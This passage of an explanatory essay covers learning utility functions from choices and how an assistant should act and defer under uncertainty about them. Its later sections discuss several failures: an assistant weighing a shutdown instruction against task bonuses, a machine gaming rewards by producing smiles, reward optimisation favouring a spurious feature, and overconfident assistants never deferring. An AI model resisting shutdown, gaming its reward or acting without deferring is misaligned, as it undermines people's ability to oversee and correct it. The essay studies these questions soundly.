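u(A, B) = 0.5 · min(A, 3) + 0.5 · B

None of the three forms can represent this, and neither can CES, because in all of them doubling both goods doubles the utility. Going from (3, 3) to (6, 6) raises Rosa's utility only from 3 to 4.5.

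Suppose the learner starts with the nine hypotheses it had for John, and Rosa chooses by the Luce rule with β = 2. She chooses 15 times between three litres of milk and one litre of each drink, and takes the milk 11 times. She then makes 15 similar choices with three litres of juice in place of the milk, and takes the juice 11 times. The substitutes function with α = 0.5 predicts almost exactly these frequencies, because it is identical to Rosa's function up to three litres of milk. The probability the learner assigns to this hypothesis rises to 99.7%.

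The shop now offers her ten litres of milk with one of juice, or three litres of each. The learner assigns a 99% probability to her taking the ten litres. But seven litres of the milk would go off, and she takes that option only 12% of the time. Observing more of her choices between small bundles would increase the learner's confidence in this wrong prediction.

Suppose she faces this larger choice 15 times and takes three of each 13 times.

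| Utility function | Posterior after 30 small choices | Posterior after 15 large ones as well | Probability of (3, 0) over (1, 1) | Probability of (3, 3) over (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, α = 0.5 | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 73% | 0.7% |
| Complements, α = 0.75 | under 0.1% | 97% | 38% | 73% |
| Rosa's own | not on the list | not on the list | 73% | 88% |

The learner now assigns 97% probability to the hypothesis that Rosa needs three litres of juice for every litre of milk. That hypothesis is false, but it makes her 45 choices more probable than the other eight do. As choices accumulate, the posterior settles on whichever hypothesis gives them the highest average log probability, even if it is false. The result therefore depends on which questions the learner happens to receive. If only one choice in twenty had involved the large bundles, the posterior would eventually have settled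 on substitutes.

A learner can catch some of these errors by comparing its predictions with the choices it has already seen. After all 45 choices, it predicts about a 38% chance that Rosa takes three litres of milk over one of each, yet she did so 11 times out of 15. After the first 30 choices, the same check would have found nothing wrong.

Including Rosa's function from the start would have helped. If its prior had been a ninth of that of ordinary substitutes, the ratio would have stayed the same through all the small choices, because the two functions predict them equally well. The learner would then have been 91% sure about the ten litres instead of 99%. But nobody can list in advance every constraint, such as a fridge, that might affect an agent's choices.

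### Flexible utility functions

Another remedy is a formula that can bend into many shapes. Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, presents an algorithm called PEARL, which fits a utility function to purchases at known prices. It works as follows:

1. Check that the purchases are consistent in Afriat's sense, and scale them down by an efficiency index if they aren't.
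2. Start with a guess at the utility function. For each purchase, find the cheapest bundle that the guess rates at least as highly as the one the buyer chose.
3. Compare its cost with what the buyer spent. Under the right utility function the two are equal, because a buyer who spends her money well couldn't have got the same utility for less.
4. Adjust the function to shrink the gap, and repeat from step 2.

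John bought six beach days at £100 each and two cruise days at £300 each, spending £1,200. If we guess that his utility is Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.25, this holiday has a utility of 2.63, and he could have had the same utility from 2.63 days of each for £1,053. The £147 difference measures the error in this guess, and it falls to zero at α = 0.5.

PEARL can fit any formula the user specifies. For cases where nobody knows the formula, Grześkiewicz supplies a neural network whose output always rises with each good and is concave, so each extra unit adds no more than the one before. She reports that on simulated purchases without noise, it recovered the utility function and predicted demand with almost no error. With noise added, PEARL still beat standard machine-learning methods at predicting demand.

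The network could approximate Rosa's utility function as closely as we like. But if a fourth litre of milk harmed her, say by making her ill, the network couldn't represent that, because its output never falls as the amount of milk increases.

A flexible model also makes the learner's predictions about large bundles unreliable. Suppose the learner knows Rosa's utilities exactly for up to three litres of milk. Since utility never falls, (10, 1) is worth at least as much as (3, 1), which is 2. Since each extra litre adds no more utility than the one before, (10, 1) is worth at most 5.5. The bundle (3, 3) is worth 3, so the probability that she chooses (10, 1) over it could be anything from 12% to 99%. A fitted network will still return a single figure from that range, but the figure will depend on the network's design and training rather than on Rosa's choices. The simple forms gave the learner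 an unjustified answer here, but elsewhere they would have let it learn from far fewer choices.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* does without a formula and puts the prior directly on functions. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, define it as a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The learner therefore starts with a bell curve for the utility of every bundle, together with a rule, the *kernel*, for how strongly the utilities of any two bundles go together. A common kernel gives the correlation

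exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length that the modeller chooses or estimates. When Rosa picks one bundle over another, functions that put the chosen bundle higher become more probable. The kernel spreads this conclusion to similar bundles, and the learner predicts her next choice by averaging over the functions, as before.

With ℓ at 2 litres, the utilities of (3, 1) and (4, 1) have a correlation of 0.88, so the learner can infer a good deal about a fourth litre. The correlation between (3, 1) and (10, 1) is only 0.002, so for ten litres the learner is practically back at its prior and gives a wide range of possible utilities. That is better than answering 99%, but the range is wider than it needs to be, because a plain Gaussian process doesn't assume that Rosa likes ten litres of milk at least as much as three, even if she can throw the extra away.

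A longer ℓ makes the predictions more certain. At ℓ = 20 litres, the correlation between (3, 1) and (10, 1) is 0.94, so the learner again extends its conclusions from small bundles to large ones with little justification, this time because of an assumption in the kernel rather than in the functional form.

The number of bundles also grows quickly with the number of goods. If the agent can have zero to nine units of each good, two goods give 100 bundles and 4,950 pairs, and three goods give 1,000 bundles and 499,500 pairs. The learner doesn't need data on every pair, but it needs observed choices near the ones it has to predict.

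Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe methods for agents who have no utility function. Someone may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and no assignment of numbers to the drinks can reproduce those preferences. A learner can instead fit a function that takes two options and predicts which one the agent will pick. This function can represent nearly any pattern of choices between pairs, but it needs a great deal of data to learn regularities that a utility function already builds in.

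### Mistakes that do not cancel out

The Luce rule allows only for random mistakes. If John occasionally ticks the wrong box, his other choices correct the learner's estimate, but if he gives in to the same temptation every evening, the learner grows more confident in the wrong conclusion each time.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies systematic mistakes using examples of people walking to lunch on a small map. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. This makes little sense whichever she prefers, because she would have kept walking if she preferred the café, and gone to a branch of the same doughnut chain nearer her starting point if she preferred doughnuts.

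They explain this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the agent divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. With k at 1 and a step of one day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth 55. But $110 in 31 days, worth 3.44, beats $100 in 30 days, worth 3.23. By the thirtieth day, the agent prefers the $100.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it and −6 one step later, while the café is worth 3 and then 7. The totals are 4 and 10, so the café is much better for her. At the start the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five. With k at 1, she values them like this:

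| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 | 3/6 + 7/7 = 1.50 |
| Outside the doughnut shop | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7.00 | 3/3 + 7/4 = 2.75 |

Alice is *naive*, because she doesn't foresee the second row when she sets out. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Her route also leads past a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

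To deal with this, the learner needs hypotheses that each describe the whole agent: the utility of each restaurant, which ones she thinks are open, whether and how steeply she discounts, whether she foresees her own discounting, and how noisy her choices are. For each combination, the learner simulates her planning to find the probability of the steps she took, then multiplies by the prior. It sums the results over everything except the utilities to get its beliefs about what she likes. From Alice's walk, it concludes that she is either extremely noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

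Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated possible explanations for the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the agent's tastes or beliefs. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

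In the third experiment, fifty people saw an agent eat at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error of 7 points already includes an even split, and the usual formula for fifty single answers gives a margin of about 14. The result still counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the favourite. If its hypotheses leave out time inconsistency, the model favours the doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

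Agreement with people is also an indirect test, because people and the model may make the same mistakes about Alice. The paper calls for better standards.

### A more human model of choice

The Luce rule also fails for choices that involve no temptation or false belief. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Seventy per cent of people prefer Paris. When a London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises from 30% to 40%. The Luce rule can't produce this rise, because under it a new option never makes an existing one more popular.

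De Peuter and colleagues instead use a model from cognitive science in which people don't know their own utilities exactly. A person gets a noisy impression of how good each option is and a somewhat unreliable sense of which option is ahead on each attribute. She combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The comparison between the two London trips is easy and favours the one with coffee, so it raises her estimate of that trip without changing her preferences. The exact calculation is too slow for learning, so they trained neural networks to approximate it.

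The new model was tested on four datasets of people's choices, one each for hotels, cars, rental properties and the shapes of voting districts. On choices left out of the fitting, its loss was about 1% to 6% lower than the Luce rule's. Another model, which learns from data how the menu shifts people's weights, did better than the new model on two of the four datasets.

The difference was much larger for the inferred utilities. Participants in the districts study had also ranked sets of districts by compactness, and the researchers compared these rankings with those implied by the utilities. The Luce rule's ranking agreed with participants' rankings on roughly 58% of pairs, and the new model's agreed on 81%. There were only six sets of districts, and the new model needed extra constraints to do this well. Still, two models that predict choices almost equally well can infer very different utilities.

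The Luce rule remains the default. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for example, treats it as the standard model and gives each option a utility that is a weighted sum of its features, much like the utility function for substitutes.

The random mistakes in the Luce rule can even help reveal an agent's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent who is still finding out what is good for her. The paper shows that assuming her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero isn't enough to learn her preferences. Someone who learns to order coffee every day may never show whether she prefers juice to tea. If she follows the Luce rule, she occasionally orders juice or tea, and how often she orders each reveals which she prefers. The paper can then bound the error in estimating her preferences. But the rule requires her to know all her utilities exactly,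 and an agent who is still learning doesn't.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

Evans and colleagues chose which mistakes to consider. It would be more satisfying if the learner could discover an agent's mistakes and preferences together from her behaviour, but Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this is impossible, even for a learner who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

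They split an agent into a *reward function*, which says what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The argument runs:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour. We only have to pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway.
2. The learner therefore needs a prior over pairs, and the obvious one favours simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair.
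3. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One says that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another says that she plans perfectly and wants only to do exactly what she does. Every pair that fits has to produce her behaviour, and these add only a few lines to a description of it.
4. If a sensible pair fits, so does its reverse, in which she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. The two programs have about the same length.
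5. The sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify her biases.
6. So a preference for simplicity will not lead the learner to the sensible pair.

The fourth step applies directly to the Luce rule. If we reverse the sign of β and of every utility, their product stays the same, and so does every choice probability. The same choices could therefore mean that John loves holidays and usually picks the better one, or that he hates them and usually picks the worse. The learner in earlier sections ruled out the second possibility only by assuming that β is positive.

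The fifth step is the least secure, and Mindermann and Armstrong present it as a conjecture. They point out that the sensible pair has to account for details such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Judgements of what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. These details make the sensible pair complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour may store her tastes and her weakness for doughnuts and calculate what she does from them. The absurd pairs, which are built from her behaviour, would then be no shorter than the sensible one. Otherwise, a similar argument would show that physicists can't find the laws of nature by preferring simple theories, since "whatever happens, happens" can also be attached to any record of events.

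Even if this objection succeeds, it doesn't address the fourth step. The sensible pair and its reverse differ in length by at most a few symbols, and which is longer may depend on the programming language.

### Where assumptions about error can come from

Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and say a learner needs some too.

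An assumption that choices can't establish may still have good support from other evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. It is very hard to believe that anyone wants to pay more for wine because of such a number, so we can call the effect a bias and correct for it. Expressions of regret are also evidence. When a smoker says she wishes she could stop, the learner gets evidence about her preferences that her cigarette purchases don't provide. The learner has to assume that she is roughly sincere, since speech is behaviour too, but this is a far weaker assumption than that she always chooses well.

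A few such assumptions can help a learner a great deal. Laidlaw and Russell study decisions under uncertainty, such as those of a quarantine official. They show that in their structured setting a learner can identify the official's exact preferences even if the official doesn't decide optimally. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives examples in which an evaluator rates pieces of code and misses a security flaw. A learner given her beliefs about the code can sometimes still infer what she values. In one example, though, her ratings also fit a reward function that favours security flaws.

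### When the assumptions are wrong

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans warn that a learner can make serious errors if its assumptions about the agent are slightly wrong. They simulated a learner observing a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A rational agent who cared about the task would start at once. After she has waited six days, a learner that allows only for random mistakes is very confident that she doesn't care. When she does the work on the last day, the learner infers that all her choices were noisy and returns to roughly its initial beliefs. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

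Adding more biases to the model may not fix this, because better prediction may not lead the learner to the right ones. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A learner that thinks he enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another learner knows about the goal but misunderstands small details of his plan, and gets two days wrong. The first learner predicts better, although it is wrong about what he wants. If a shortcut to the goal appears, it will expect him to carry on with the boring work.

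Steinhardt and Evans's last example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in nearly every situation one could construct. They think the theory may still be false, and that we can tell only by drawing on what we know about addiction, not by observing more of his choices.

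Errors in a learned utility function matter more once a system acts on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies a learned reward that mixes how acceptable an answer actually is with a spurious feature that happened to earn good ratings. Training then reweights each answer's probability in proportion to exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. In the paper's two-answer example, the reward seemed predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of answers people would accept.

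For example, suppose a chatbot starts out giving two answers equally often, and people would accept the first 60% of the time and the second 50%. The learned reward is 70% acceptability and 30% length, with length scored 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, which is longer. The first answer's reward is then 0.42 and the second's is 0.65. With λ at 1, the chatbot gives the worse answer 56% of the time, and acceptance falls from 55% to 54%. With λ at 0.1, it gives the worse answer 91% of the time, and acceptance falls to 51%.

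## How should an assistant act when it only partly knows the agent's utility function?

So far the learner has only had to predict what John would book. Suppose it now has to book for him. An *assistant* here is a learner that also acts for the agent and tries to do what is best according to the agent's own utility function.

The assistant must book either five days each of beach and cruise, (5, 5), or thirty beach days with two cruise days, (30, 2), at the same price. After John's two earlier choices, averaging over the nine hypotheses gives a 66% chance that he would pick (5, 5) himself. But the usual rule for acting is to average utilities over the hypotheses, and that average can favor (30, 2) instead. A strong preference and a very strong one both make a choice almost certain, so they count about equally in a prediction, but the very strong one counts for more in an average of utilities.

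### Expected expected utility

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, discusses this rule for programs that make decisions on a user's behalf. The name contains "expected" twice because the program averages over what might happen and then over what the user might value:

EEU(action) = sum over utility functions of P(u) × [sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)]

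John's packages have no uncertain outcomes, so the inner sum is just the utility of the package.

Daniel Dewey proposed a similar rule for machines in 2011. According to LessWrong's *value learning*, an entry on an online forum, he worried that a machine trained on rewards would maximise those rewards instead of what people value. He suggested giving it a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on everything it has observed and done. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the machine weighs each possible future by the probabilities it would hold if that future came about:

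value of an action = sum over futures of P(future | action) × [sum over utility functions of P(u | future) × u(future)]

This gives the assistant a reason to ask questions, because an answer would let it act on better information. If it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the result is the same as applying expected expected utility to whole plans. If it used a cruder rule, such as taking every smile as proof of satisfaction, it could score well by producing smiles.

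### A recommendation that depends on units

The table applies the rule to John. A positive number favours (5, 5), and a negative one favours (30, 2).

| Form | Posterior | Average difference in utility | Posterior × difference | Same, with complements doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 16% | −4.26 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Complements | 48% | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 36% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
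| Total | | | −0.10 | 0.43 |

(The last column misses its total by 0.01 because of rounding.)

With the original formulas, the assistant should book (30, 2), although John would probably pick (5, 5). Substitutes are the least probable form of his utility function, but under that form the thirty beach days add so much utility that (30, 2) has the higher expected utility.

The last column doubles the utility of every bundle under complements and halves β for that form. This rescaling changes no choice probability, so the posteriors and the 66% stay the same, but the assistant should now book (5, 5). Raising the complements utilities by just 20% is enough to reverse the recommendation, and no choice John could make would show which scale is right.

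Boutilier warned that decisions made this way are sensitive to how one represents the utility function, and he used the axioms of decision theory to work out when such decisions are sensible.

The same problem comes up wherever people add utilities from different sources. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) points out that u and 2u represent one person's preferences equally well, but 2u gives that person more influence over a group's total. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers a machine that divides its belief between moral theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight. Utilitarianism and a theory based on duties may have no common unit.

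One reply is that β should be the same under every form, since the same John is choosing. Utility would then be measured by how reliably he picks the better option. But if a man nearly always picks the same holiday, we can't tell from his choices alone whether he cares a great deal about it or just reads brochures carefully.

### Putting the hypotheses on a common scale

Researchers often set the scale of a utility function by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utilities that are weighted sums, and makes either the weights or their squares add up to 1, depending on the algorithm. This is harmless when the aim is to find one person's ranking, but it doesn't help with John, because the weights in all three of his formulas already add up to 1.

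We could instead use the earlier common scale, on which one day of each good has a utility of 1, and adjust β to keep the predictions the same. The assistant should then book (5, 5), which comes out ahead by 0.68. This is reasonable if one day of each is equally good for John under every hypothesis, but nothing he has done supports that.

We could also use Helzner's scale, which runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses this scale for a decision-maker whose utility function is only partly known. If the two packages are the only outcomes, the better one gets 1 and the other gets 0 under each hypothesis. The average for (5, 5) is then the probability that it is the better package, 72%.

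This makes the recommendation depend on what else is for sale. Suppose the packages are (5, 5) and (20, 3). The averages are again 0.72 and 0.28, so the assistant should book (5, 5). Then the travel agent adds an eight-day cruise with no beach, (0, 8). No hypothesis ranks the cruise first, but it is worth zero under complements and Cobb-Douglas, which widens the range for those forms and shrinks the gap between the other two packages. Under substitutes with α at 0.25, the cruise falls between the other two, so their gap doesn't change. The averages become 0.80 for (5, 5) and 0.81 for (20, 3), so the assistant should switch to (20, 3).

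A fixed range would prevent this, but then somebody has to decide what the best possible holiday is.

### Following the predicted choice

The assistant could book whatever John is most likely to pick. He picks (5, 5) with 66% probability on every scale, provided β changes to match, so this rule avoids the problem of units.

An assistant that follows the agent's predicted choice ignores how much is at stake. Suppose there is a 60% chance that John slightly prefers a hotel with a sea view, and a 40% chance that the feather pillows there would make him seriously ill. The assistant would book that hotel. Most of us would book the other one, because we don't need an exact common scale to see that an allergic reaction matters more than a view. The assistant's rule avoids arbitrary units, but it does so by discarding information that we sometimes have.

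### Limiting the damage

Boutilier's lecture notes for the University of Toronto describe *maximin*, a decision rule that uses no probabilities and picks the action with the best worst outcome. Across John's hypotheses, the lowest utility is 1.25 for (5, 5) and 0.5 for (30, 2), so maximin favours (5, 5).

A related rule is to minimise the most utility John could lose from a wrong booking. He could lose 18 units with (5, 5) but at most 1.5 with (30, 2), so the assistant would book (30, 2). The loss of 18 occurs only if the goods are substitutes with α at 0.75, a hypothesis with a posterior of about 1 in 24,000. If the assistant ignores every hypothesis below 5%, the largest losses are 4 for (5, 5) and 1.5 for (30, 2), so it would still book (30, 2). But tripling the complements utilities would then raise the 1.5 to 4.5, and the assistant would book (5, 5) instead.

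Worst-case rules therefore need a common scale too. A recommendation holds under every possible rescaling only when every hypothesis supports it. Every hypothesis ranks (5, 5) above (4, 4), for example, but an assistant that acted only on such comparisons would rarely book anything.

### Asking John

The assistant could also let John choose. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) notes that the value of information can show whether a question about someone's utilities is worth asking. This value is the expected utility of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected utility of acting now.

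On the original scale, letting John choose between (5, 5) and (30, 2) is worth 0.75 more than booking (30, 2), even allowing for his mistakes at β = 2. With complements doubled, it is worth 0.82 more than booking (5, 5). The better package to book without asking depends on the scale, but the assistant should ask in both cases. The conclusion that it should ask is also much more robust than the choice of package, since booking (5, 5) without asking would be better only if the complements scale were more than 23 times the original.

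If John never made mistakes, asking him would be at least as good as either booking under every hypothesis, so no rescaling could make asking worse than booking. Asking leaves the decision to John, who only has to consult his own utility function, though the assistant still doesn't learn which scale is right.

But asking takes John's time, if nothing else, and the assistant has to weigh this against the gain in utility. The comparison is difficult because utility has no absolute scale. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, therefore express the disutility of a message as a fraction of the utility of the status quo.

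### When an assistant should defer

Their paper is about when an assistant that has learned someone's utility from choices should leave a decision to that person. It builds on a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a human can switch a robot off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three authors, extends the analysis with customer service as the running example.

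Suppose an online shop's employee normally refunds faulty products at once, and the assistant has thought of asking customers to return the product for inspection first. The game runs like this:

1. The employee has a utility function, which the assistant doesn't know. The assistant's prior is a Gaussian process.
2. The assistant sees a set of her past choices, some of them mistaken, and updates on them.
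3. It can carry out its proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to her.
4. If it defers, she allows the proposal or stops it, and may again make a mistake.

The assistant's payoff is the agent's true utility from the outcome. The agent makes mistakes because bell-shaped noise is added to each option's utility, which gives nearly the same S-shaped curve of choice probabilities as the Luce rule.

Let m be the assistant's best estimate of how much better the proposal is than the status quo, and s the standard deviation of its belief about this. Let n be the standard deviation of the noise in her comparison. The formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

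value of deferring = m · Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) · φ(m/t), where t = √(s² + n²)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Carrying out the proposal is worth m, and the status quo is worth 0. The table gives the value of deferring when m is 0.5, so the assistant should defer if that value is above 0.5.

| Assistant's uncertainty (s) | She never errs (n = 0) | She sometimes errs (n = 1) |
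|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

If the human never errs, deferring to her does no harm, and it helps whenever the assistant might be wrong. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is certain, deferring can only replace the right decision with a mistake. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to an imperfect human, but the second row shows that it isn't sufficient. If sending a message reduces utility, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes, because deferring and acting alone would otherwise tie at 0.50.

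An assistant should represent its uncertainty, whether or not its best guess is right. If it used only the most probable hypothesis about John, complements with α at 0.5, it would calculate that booking (5, 5) is worth 1.5 more than (30, 2) and that asking him is worth only 1.43 more. So it would book (5, 5) without asking, even though that hypothesis has a posterior probability of only 28%.

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Assistants using three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer, and the three methods differed little from one another. The first paper concludes that designers should not estimate utility with a model, such as a neural network, that gives no measure of uncertainty. Neural networks can be built to report uncertainty,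 so this is an argument only against point estimates.

The second paper also considers how the assistant should choose its proposal. One strategy is to propose whatever the human is most likely to accept. Benavoli and colleagues call this "corporate", because it leads to many exchanges and companies often charge by use. If the assistant knows her utilities and she never errs, she is certain to accept any improvement on the status quo, so this strategy gives the assistant no reason to look for the best one.

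### Options the agent cannot compare

People sometimes have two aims and no settled way of trading them off. Suppose John wants to relax and to please his sister, who loves cruises. A beach package is 2 units better than a cruise for relaxing and 1 unit worse for pleasing his sister. If the travel agent makes him choose, he may give more weight to relaxing on one day and to his sister on another.

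In the second paper's model, the weight on the first aim varies around a mean w, with standard deviation τ. If the differences on the two aims are d₁ and d₂, the probability of choosing the first option is approximately

Φ( [w·d₁ + (1−w)·d₂] / [τ · |d₁ − d₂|] )

With w at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, John turns down the beach package about 5% of the time. If the package were instead 0.75 better for relaxing and 0.25 better for his sister, its average advantage would still be 0.5, but he would always take it. He makes no mistakes in either case, but his refusals in the first case look like mistakes. An assistant that is certain of his utilities would then have no reason to defer to him.

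Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and learning a separate utility function for each aim. One option then beats another only if it is better on the relevant aims, so the assistant doesn't need to weigh the aims against each other. By this standard, deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting. This is weaker than the original result, because the theory doesn't determine what the assistant should do when the options are incomparable.

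They also argue that the usual way of training chatbots is "flawed from the start" because it makes people choose between two answers. That seems too strong. Forced choices do hide incomparability, but in their own model, forced choices rule out deferring only when the assistant also has no uncertainty.

### Giving an instruction priority

Deferring is only useful if the assistant obeys the answer, and the second paper applies similar reasoning to an instruction to shut down. Suppose the assistant gets a bonus of 10 for obeying and 3 for each task it finishes. It should obey if that means abandoning three tasks, but not four. With enough tasks left to finish, any finite bonus is too small to make obeying the better choice.

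Benavoli and colleagues instead use a *lexicographic* utility, which compares obedience first and considers tasks only to break ties. They call this "non-Archimedean" in their title because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience. The approach suits clear instructions whose consequences people have prepared for. It works badly for a rule such as "do not kill", because driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the assistant could never fetch anything by car.

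### What the result assumes

The proofs assume that the assistant and the human share a prior and know how noisy her choices are. Benavoli and colleagues say that a shared prior is unlikely in practice and leave the effect of other priors to future work. They also assume that the assistant's only goal is the human's utility. They treat acting without deferring as evading supervision, but an assistant that acts without asking won't necessarily resist being switched off.

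The prior also sets the scale of the utilities. When the human makes mistakes, the assistant averages gains and losses across utility functions, so its decision to defer can depend on the units, as John's booking did. If the human never errs, deferring to her is best on any scale.

The most serious assumption is that the assistant's uncertainty is realistic. After Rosa's thirty small choices between milk and juice, the learner was almost certain of a false utility function. An assistant with those beliefs would assign a utility 2.5 higher to ten litres of milk and one of juice than to three litres of each, and would expect to gain nothing by asking her. It would buy the ten litres of milk and one of juice, and seven litres of the milk would spoil.
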